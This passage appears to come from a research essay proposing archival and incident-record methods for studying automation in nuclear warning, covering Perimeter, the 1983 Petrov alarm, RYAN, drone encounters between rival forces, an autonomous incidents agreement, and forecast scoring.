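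David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes a fully automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders considered and rejected. Perimeter is an especially valuable case because one government accepted one form of automation and refused another within a few years. But nobody outside Russia has seen the papers that record those decisions, and the evidence comes largely from former officials and designers. A typical example, listed in a National Security Archive finding aid (2014), is a 1993 interview with Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a Soviet research institute. It appears in a volume that its compilers called "testimonial evidence". Such witnesses may want to make the system sound cleverer or safer than it was, and they can't say what other people wrote in meetings they did not attend.

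The reported motive was to make leaders sure of retaliation, so that they could wait instead of launching on a doubtful warning. If that is true, automation was meant to relieve time pressure on the leadership, which counts against the simplest form of the speed claim. The Soviet Union also never told the United States that the system existed, so deterring the United States can hardly have been its main purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the automated-threat claim.

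It is harder to judge whether the officers in the bunker were a real safeguard. Borrie quotes the worry that officers drilled to follow a checklist become "just another cog". The training manuals would help to settle this by showing whether the officers were told to seek other evidence, which would make them a check on the system, or to launch as soon as all the conditions were met.

On the American side, the evidence is also incomplete. The claim that Washington never built such a system because it feared accidents rests on a 2009 magazine article, and researchers would need to find out whether any official body ever considered one. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argues against a suggestion by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that the United States consider its own Dead Hand, but that debate was between commentators and required no government decision, so it doesn't count as official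 consideration.

### The 1983 alarm and the RYAN model

The records are even sparser for the Soviet satellites that gave Petrov his false warning. According to Borrie, the system reported only five American missiles, which Petrov thought too few for a real attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false reading. A retired general's memoirs and Petrov himself made the incident public in the 1990s.

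Whether Petrov's case supports or weakens the over-reliance claim depends on what the rules required him to do. If watch officers had to wait for radar confirmation, he followed a sound procedure and the safeguard worked. If they had to report any warning that the computer rated as reliable, he broke the rules, and a more obedient officer might have passed the warning on. Petrov's recollection isn't enough to establish which rule applied. Researchers need the operating instructions, the watch log, and the papers from when the Soviet Union put the satellites into service, which would show whether anyone knew about the reflections. None of these is public.

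RYAN was a Soviet intelligence programme that looked for signs of a coming nuclear attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech about it by the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, found in KGB files in Ukraine. Andropov told his officers that from 1981 their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The speech is good evidence of what the KGB's leaders wanted, but it doesn't describe the programme's computer model.

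For their account of the model, historians rely on a top secret report that a US presidential advisory board wrote in 1990. The board described a KGB program that combined about 40,000 weighted factors into a single score for Soviet strength relative to that of the United States. The board drew on intelligence reporting that is still partly blacked out. It concluded more broadly that the United States may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

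RYAN is the closest historical parallel to a modern decision-support system that predicts an attack. It may have frightened Soviet leaders, or it may only have reflected fears they already had. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that his colleagues abroad reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe them. To test which explanation is right, a historian would compare the dates of RYAN's scores with the dates of leaders' decisions. If leaders took precautions after a score fell, and not before, the model probably influenced them. No published document makes that comparison possible.

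### Predictions the files could separate

These cases involve two recurring disputes, one about what leads states to automate and one about what happens to human checks when they do.

| Prediction | What the files should contain if it is true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure leads states to automate | Planning papers that count minutes of warning; more automation soon after the enemy deploys faster missiles | Fits the American decision to use warning computers |
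| Distrust of subordinates leads states to automate | Papers about officers who might hesitate or act alone; machines that take over tasks officers had time to do | Little in public; Perimeter gave a few officers more authority |
| Automation displaces human checks | Fewer people whose agreement a launch requires after the machine arrives | Perimeter could bypass many layers of command |
| Automation prompts new human checks | New confirmation rules that accompany the machine | American checks came after false alarms |

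The last row depends on dates. NORAD's computers went into service in 1979, and the new rules on confirmation followed in 1980, prompted by the false alarms rather than by automation itself. If states generally add such checks only after a failure, the period just after a state installs a new system is the most dangerous. Three false alarms in eight months are too few to establish that pattern.

Governments can also create some of the time pressure themselves. The National Security Archive (2019) found that American planners had classed Soviet command centres and missile bases as "time urgent" targets, to be hit as soon as warning arrived. When officials complain in a memo that they have only minutes to decide, the cause may therefore be the war plan as much as the speed of enemy missiles. Coders should record these two causes separately.

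### A coding scheme

The case list has to come first, because researchers who already know the stories will be tempted to pick cases that fit their view. A registered selection rule might include every occasion between 1950 and 1991 on which an American, Soviet, British or French official body accepted or rejected a new machine function in nuclear warning or in sending launch orders. Researchers would build the list from budgets, committee minutes and test programmes rather than books about near misses, and publish it before reading the case files.

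Two coders then read each file independently and answer the same questions:

- Which motives do people give in papers written before the decision?
- How many minutes of warning did planners expect at the time?
- How many people had to agree before forces moved, one year before the machine entered service and one year after?
- Did operators see the design while it could still change?
- Does each answer rest on a document from the time, a later inquiry, or an interview?

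Coders need separate codes for "no" and "no evidence", because a blacked-out page may contain an objection. As far as possible, someone else should remove references to later accidents from the files, so that coders don't read carelessness into memos about a system because they know it eventually failed.

Coders who guessed would still agree some of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

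κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ the share expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 34 of 40 decisions about whether time pressure was the main motive, and each answers "yes" 70% of the time. Then pₒ is 0.85, pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and κ is 0.64. Many researchers would accept that figure, though it is much less impressive than 85% agreement sounds. A low kappa would be informative too, because it would suggest that historians who confidently name a motive are reading it into the files.

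With about 40 decisions, the study could detect only large differences. If governments accepted 16 of 20 proposals when they expected little warning of an attack, and 8 of 20 when they expected more, the difference would be statistically significant. But rejected proposals are the most likely to be missing from the archives, because governments are less likely to keep files on systems they never built. If 20 rejections were missing from the first group, its true acceptance rate would be 40%, the same as the second group's. Researchers should publish that number with the result so readers can judge whether so many missing rejections are plausible.

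### What old machines can't show

Archival evidence about why governments buy machines, how they treat operators' complaints and when they add safeguards should apply fairly well to AI, because it concerns organisations. Evidence about how operators catch errors applies much less well, because Cold War warning computers followed fixed rules that engineers could read, at least in principle. A learned model derives its rules from data, and its developers often can't explain a particular answer.

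The false numbers in the June 1980 alarm were random, differed between command posts, and contradicted the raw sensor data. An AI system that merged all the sensor data into one assessment and sent it to every command post could remove all three clues that an alarm was false. Its mistakes might also look like a plausible attack. The officers' success in recognizing the 1980 alarm as false is therefore weak evidence that their successors would do as well with such a system. The 1980 case does suggest keeping a direct feed from the sensors that bypasses the model as a safeguard.

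### Getting hold of the files

Researchers have two main ways to get American records released. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for documents on a subject. The agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days, but it can withhold classified material, and the requester can appeal and then sue. Under mandatory declassification review, the requester identifies a specific document, and officials read it line by line and release what they no longer consider sensitive. The requester can appeal a refusal to a panel drawn from several agencies. This review is the usual route for Carter's White House papers, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

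Both routes are slow and unpredictable. Officials did not declassify Brown's 1979 memo in full until 2013. The National Security Archive took twelve years to obtain the 1990 report on the war scare. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, asked several agencies about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Most denied having any documents, the first release took nearly two years, and the second took another year. History News Network reported that when researchers asked the National Security Agency about Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983, the agency refused to release its own documents but sent a printout of a Wikipedia article that it had reviewed and stamped.

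A team should file its Freedom of Information Act requests on the day it registers the case list, and code what is already public while it waits. The classified version of Hart and Goldwater's report would be a good first target. Contractors' files are harder to get because the act generally doesn't cover private companies, and Ding had to fill that gap with interviews. The public record also overrepresents famous alarms, because requesters tend to ask about them. Requesting routine procurement files would correct some of that bias.

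Russian records on Perimeter and the warning satellites remain largely closed, as do Chinese records on nuclear command. Archives in former Soviet republics and allies fill part of the Russian gap. The text of Andropov's speech came from Ukraine, and East German intelligence files contain instructions on RYAN's indicators. These archives hold what Moscow told its subordinates and allies, which would not usually include its reasons for building a launch system. Chinese records have no comparable substitute, so any pattern the study found would rest mainly on American decisions, and the Soviet cases could only partly check it.

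## Records of encounters with uncrewed and autonomous systems

Governments keep most of their files on nuclear warning closed, but rival forces meet at sea and in the air every week, and some of these encounters become public within hours. A standing record would list every encounter involving at least one uncrewed system and how each side responded. It should also list similar encounters between crewed forces, because without them nobody can tell whether the absence of a crew made a difference.

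Records of these encounters show how states act when they have something to lose, which surveys and games can't. But drones and crewed aircraft aren't randomly assigned to encounters, because commanders choose which to send. Researchers could use the records to test two claims at low levels of escalation. To test the claim about misattribution, they would count how often a state first blames the wrong owner and check whether it acts before anyone corrects the error. To test the claim about speed, they would check whether states that respond within minutes respond more forcefully.

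### Five encounters

| Encounter | System and control | Attribution | Response | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea, December 2016 | American underwater glider on a programmed course | Both sides known at once | A Chinese navy ship seized it, and the United States protested | China returned it after five days |
| Strait of Hormuz, June 2019 | American Global Hawk surveillance drone on a largely programmed route, with a ground crew supervising | Both sides known, location disputed | Iran shot it down, and the United States prepared air strikes | President Trump called off the strikes |
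| Black Sea, March 2023 | American MQ-9 Reaper drone, remotely piloted | Both sides known, but Russia denied contact | A Russian fighter hit it, and the United States protested | The drone crashed, and American flights continued |
| Poland, September 2025 | About 20 Russian drones, apparently on programmed routes | Poland blamed Russia within hours, intent disputed | NATO fighters shot some down | NATO reinforced its eastern air defences |
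| North Korea, September 2025 to January 2026 | Small drones flown by South Korean civilians, control unclear | Disputed for months | North Korea said it had shot one down and threatened retaliation | South Korea's president expressed regret |

Nobody died in these encounters, and no state that lost a system killed anyone in retaliation. The United States came closest to doing so in 2019. Trump said he stopped strikes on Iran because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone, and officials told reporters that American forces had carried out a cyberattack instead. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. Both men had reason to appear restrained, but their accounts fit Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which teams retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew.

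The Korean case is the most relevant to the misattribution claim, because a nuclear-armed state accused a rival government over flights that civilians had carried out. In January 2026 North Korea released photographs of drone wreckage. ARY News' *N. Korea demands detailed 'explanation' from Seoul over drone incursion* (2026) reported that South Korea's defence ministry replied that its military did not operate that model. In April, DroneXL's *South Korea’s Lee Becomes First President to Express Regret to North Korea* (2026) reported that a government investigation had found that an intelligence employee and two serving officers had helped the civilians. The North's accusation was therefore partly right and the South's first denial incomplete.

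North Korea threatened counterattacks if the drone flights recurred, The Republic reported, but carried out none before the facts emerged. Its reply to President Lee Jae Myung's expression of regret was unusually conciliatory, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea shows rare civility toward South after President Lee expresses regret*. The North's restraint gives some support to the view that a government unsure who is responsible will wait, although a small surveillance drone gave it little reason to respond quickly.

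These five cases are as unrepresentative as the Cold War's famous near misses, so they can't show how encounters usually end. As far as is publicly known, none involved a machine using force without a human decision.

### What existing datasets leave out

Political scientists who study conflict short of war often use the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, which rank threats, displays and uses of force between states. The current version ends in 2014. ACLED, which tracks political violence worldwide, groups drone strikes with strikes by crewed aircraft and omits most interceptions in which nobody fires.

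The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, covers mostly civilian incidents. It includes the Soviet false alarm of 1983, although that involved no modern AI. A drone that crosses a border and returns without harming anyone would not normally qualify. These sources could supply some of the serious cases, but not the total number of encounters needed to calculate how often serious cases occur.

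### A coding scheme

Researchers could count an encounter as starting when one side detects a rival's military or suspected military system within a set distance of its own forces, or inside territory it claims. Two coders would then fill in the same fields independently.

| Field | What coders record |
|---|---|
| Setting | Calm, tense, or fighting nearby |
| System | Crewed or uncrewed, armed or unarmed |
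| Control | Remote, programmed route, autonomous or unknown, with the evidence |
| Attribution | The owner first named, the owner finally established, and both dates |
| Timing | Minutes from detection to the first action, and whether a person approved it |
| Response of the side that detected the system | 0 to 5 |
| Response of the owner | 0 to 5 |
| Consequences | Deaths, and any change in nuclear alert |
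| Sources | One side, both sides or independent |

On the response scale, 0 is tracking only, 1 is a warning or protest, 2 is a close interception or jamming, 3 is the seizure, damage or destruction of the system, 4 is an attack on other forces or territory, and 5 is a nuclear alert or nuclear use. Scores of 3 or more count as serious. Destroying a system scores 3 whether or not it has a crew, because ranking the loss of a crew higher would make crewed encounters look more escalatory by definition. Coders record deaths separately.

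Each side's response needs its own score because removing the crew may make the side that meets the system readier to shoot and the owner less inclined to retaliate. In the glider and Reaper cases, the side that met the system scored 3 and the owner scored 1.

The coding rules also have to settle awkward cases in advance. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons moved from Belarus towards NATO's border on one night in November 2026. If coders counted each balloon as an uncrewed system, that night alone would make uncrewed encounters look much safer. Missiles need a rule too. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) describes an Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022, which India called an accident. The case matters because both states have nuclear weapons, but it belongs in a separate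 list because a missile is not an uncrewed vehicle in the usual sense.

### Why uneventful encounters matter

Comparing the risk of crewed and uncrewed encounters requires records of all encounters, including those that drew no serious response. Suppose 12 of 400 crewed encounters and 6 of 100 uncrewed ones drew serious responses. The rates are 3% and 6%, so an uncrewed encounter is twice as likely to become serious. A reader who saw only the 18 serious cases might conclude that crewed encounters are twice as dangerous.

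Both rates are uncertain because there are so few serious cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2% for crewed encounters and from 2.8% to 12.5% for uncrewed ones. The uncrewed rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.2 times the crewed rate, so the data are compatible with no difference. Researchers would need about 750 encounters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 3% and 6%. They would need more if many encounters came from the same few weeks of tension, because such encounters are not independent.

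Even a precise difference might come from where states send their drones. The invented totals could break down like this:

| Setting | Crewed: serious responses | Uncrewed: serious responses |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 of 350 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Tense | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Total | 12 of 400 (3%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |

Here, having no crew makes no difference in either setting. The overall rate is higher for uncrewed systems only because half of their encounters happened in tense conditions, compared with one in eight for crewed systems. Researchers should therefore record the setting before they know how an encounter ended.

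Missing entries can create a false difference as well. If observers had failed to log another 100 uneventful drone encounters, the true uncrewed rate would be 6 in 200, or 3%, the same as the crewed rate. Such gaps are plausible because small drones are hard to detect and uneventful encounters rarely make the news. South Korean civilians sent drones north four times, according to The Standard's *South Korea says civilians sent drones to North Korea four times*. Arab News reported that two of the flights passed over the city of Kaesong and returned. North Korea publicly complained about one flight in September and one in January, so a record based on its complaints would probably have missed half the flights.

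Uneventful cases can also be informative. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* that in November 2026 Poland's military authorised its forces to shoot down a Russian drone, then held fire when it turned east. Testing the speed claim requires cases like this, in which the delay between permission and firing gave the drone time to leave. With minute-by-minute times, researchers could see how often delay prevents a shot. They could not just compare fast and slow responses, though, because states react fastest to the systems that look most dangerous.

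A few days later, a drone briefly entered Latvia. Cole (2026) reported in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that the Latvian military launched an interceptor drone, but when it returned it was still unclear where the intruder had come from or whether anyone had destroyed it. Coders should enter the owner as "unknown" even if they suspect Russia, because they can't use the case to measure misattribution if they guess.

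### From Incidents at Sea to autonomous incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union once exchanged some of this information directly. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for ships and aircraft that met on or over the high seas, and required an annual meeting to review compliance. The naval historian David Winkler describes how these reviews worked in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing that year's review, but a Pentagon legal adviser argued that it was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

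The meetings led to changes on both sides. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them. The Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. US and Russian delegations were still meeting in May 2021, according to the US Navy.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" on the same model. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other states' forces. Governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult each other after incidents and possibly set up a hotline.

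Horowitz and Scharre point out that other states can see how a drone behaves but can't inspect its software, so a rule about keeping a safe distance is easier to check than a limit on autonomy. Ideally, the rules would also be self-enforcing. For example, if a state announces that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon, others have a reason not to shoot first. They acknowledge that rules fail when states gain by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

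The existing agreements have gaps that such a deal could fill. The Russian pilots in the Black Sea dumped fuel on the American drone and flew in front of it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The US–China agreement of 2014 on naval and air encounters appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It includes a rule against shining lasers at people but does not address whether commanders may blind a drone's sensors.

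Governments have not taken up the proposal. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study its feasibility, and a workshop for AI companies, governments and armed forces. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* later argued that it was a good time for such an agreement because military AI was maturing but had not yet taken its final form. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz still presented the agreement as something states might negotiate. He worried that sharing information could reveal capabilities or help a rival make its AI more reliable.

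He also said the 1972 agreement had only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study for the same think tank, CNAS, Thomas Shugart credits the agreement with fewer and less severe collisions, but notes that Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement the agreement caused, because relations were thawing generally at the time. If a common record were begun before a new agreement, researchers could compare encounters before and after it.

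### Scoring forecasts

Researchers could also check predictions against such a record. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot with 36 people, including skilled forecasters and nuclear specialists. At three workshops in 2024, they considered invented crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of it escalating to 100 more deaths, then to a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of nuclear weapons in the region, American nuclear use and finally a nuclear attack on a US state.

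Participants' estimates of the chance that one crisis with China would end in all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis ran once every second, one participant's estimates implied that such a war would occur after eleven seconds on average, and another's implied that it would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Expertise made no difference to how likely participants thought escalation was. The researchers attribute the spread to deep disagreement about how escalation works, and note that forecasters lack the data they normally use to calibrate their judgement.

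Encounter records could supply such data for the lowest steps. Before each month began, forecasters would estimate the chance that an encounter of a given kind would lead to a serious response, or that the state first blamed would prove to be the wrong one. Two common scores compare a forecast probability p with the outcome. The Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose that 6 of 100 encounters turn serious and three forecasters each give the same probability every time:

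| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.060 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.31 |

The forecaster who said 5% does best on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. But the forecaster who said 0.1% has a Brier score almost as good, despite being wrong by a factor of 60. The logarithmic score is the better choice for rare events because it heavily penalizes forecasts that treat an event as nearly impossible when it then happens, and so it ranks the 0.1% forecast last.

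Forecasting small incidents well would not show that someone can forecast nuclear war reliably. All five encounters above stayed below the starting point of Carnegie's crises, so a useful forecasting ladder would need lower rungs, such as shots fired and a first death. Suppose one person gives each of Carnegie's five steps a 10% chance and another gives each 1%. They would put the chance of reaching the top at one in 100,000 and one in ten billion, respectively. Even if the record showed who was right about the first step, their combined estimates for the other four would still differ by a factor of 10,000.

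### What the record could miss

Autonomy is the hardest field to fill in. According to Shugart's CNAS study, outsiders can verify an uncrewed system's position, movements, markings and, in some cases, weapons. They usually can't tell whether a person or software is controlling it, what rules of engagement it follows, or which state owns it if several countries have bought the same model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear inspections, where inspectors could measure a Soviet missile's neutrons to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement exists for AI. The record would therefore be much better for comparing crewed with uncrewed systems than for comparing remotely piloted systems with autonomous ones.

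Knowing who owns a drone may not show who is responsible for an incursion. In June 2026 Latvia blamed Russian electronic warfare for the presence of a drone shot down over its territory, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*. If one state can divert another's drone, coders need to record separately who launched it and who diverted it.

States also hide encounters that embarrass them and exaggerate those that help them. In August 1964 the US Navy reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin that appears never to have happened, and the United States used the report to justify widening the war. Coders should keep the first version of every entry and add dated corrections, because leaders act on what they believe at the time.

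The Tonkin case shows that a minor or imaginary clash can lead to a major war, but Shugart notes that few major wars have begun by accident. Small clashes with drones might prevent larger ones. He suggests that leaders could use uncrewed systems as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, to show resolve without killing anyone. If so, drone incidents could become more common while the risk of nuclear war fell. The record can show whether small encounters become larger ones, but the number of drone incidents does not measure nuclear danger.

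### A public record or a confidential exchange

Researchers could start a public record now from news reports, official statements, and ship and aircraft tracking data. Anyone could check it, and it could cover states that refuse to talk to each other. Its main weakness is that it would miss uneventful encounters. Some governments already publish some of the data needed. Japan's defence ministry reports how often its fighters scramble and which countries' aircraft they respond to. If other governments published monthly totals for crewed and uncrewed encounters, researchers could calculate incident rates without learning where any radar is.

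In a confidential exchange, armed forces could compare radar tracks, timings and even how autonomous their systems were, but they would still have reasons to withhold details. Shugart notes that a state may provoke a rival's drone to learn how it reacts, and a detailed log would provide the same information more easily. China has also tended to treat military talks as a reward for better American behaviour, so an exchange could stop when it was most needed.

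If both sides shared their logs, they could estimate how many encounters neither had recorded. Suppose one navy logs 80 encounters, the other logs 60, and 40 appear in both logs. The first navy logged 40 of the second's 60, or two thirds. If it logged the same share of all encounters, the true total is 80 ÷ ⅔, or 120. The two logs contain 100 different encounters, so about 20 are missing from both. The actual number is probably higher, because dramatic encounters are more likely to appear in both logs.

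The two navies could publish that estimate alongside yearly counts of encounters and serious responses, and keep the individual cases secret. Outsiders could then correct the rates in the public record and score forecasts against the official totals.
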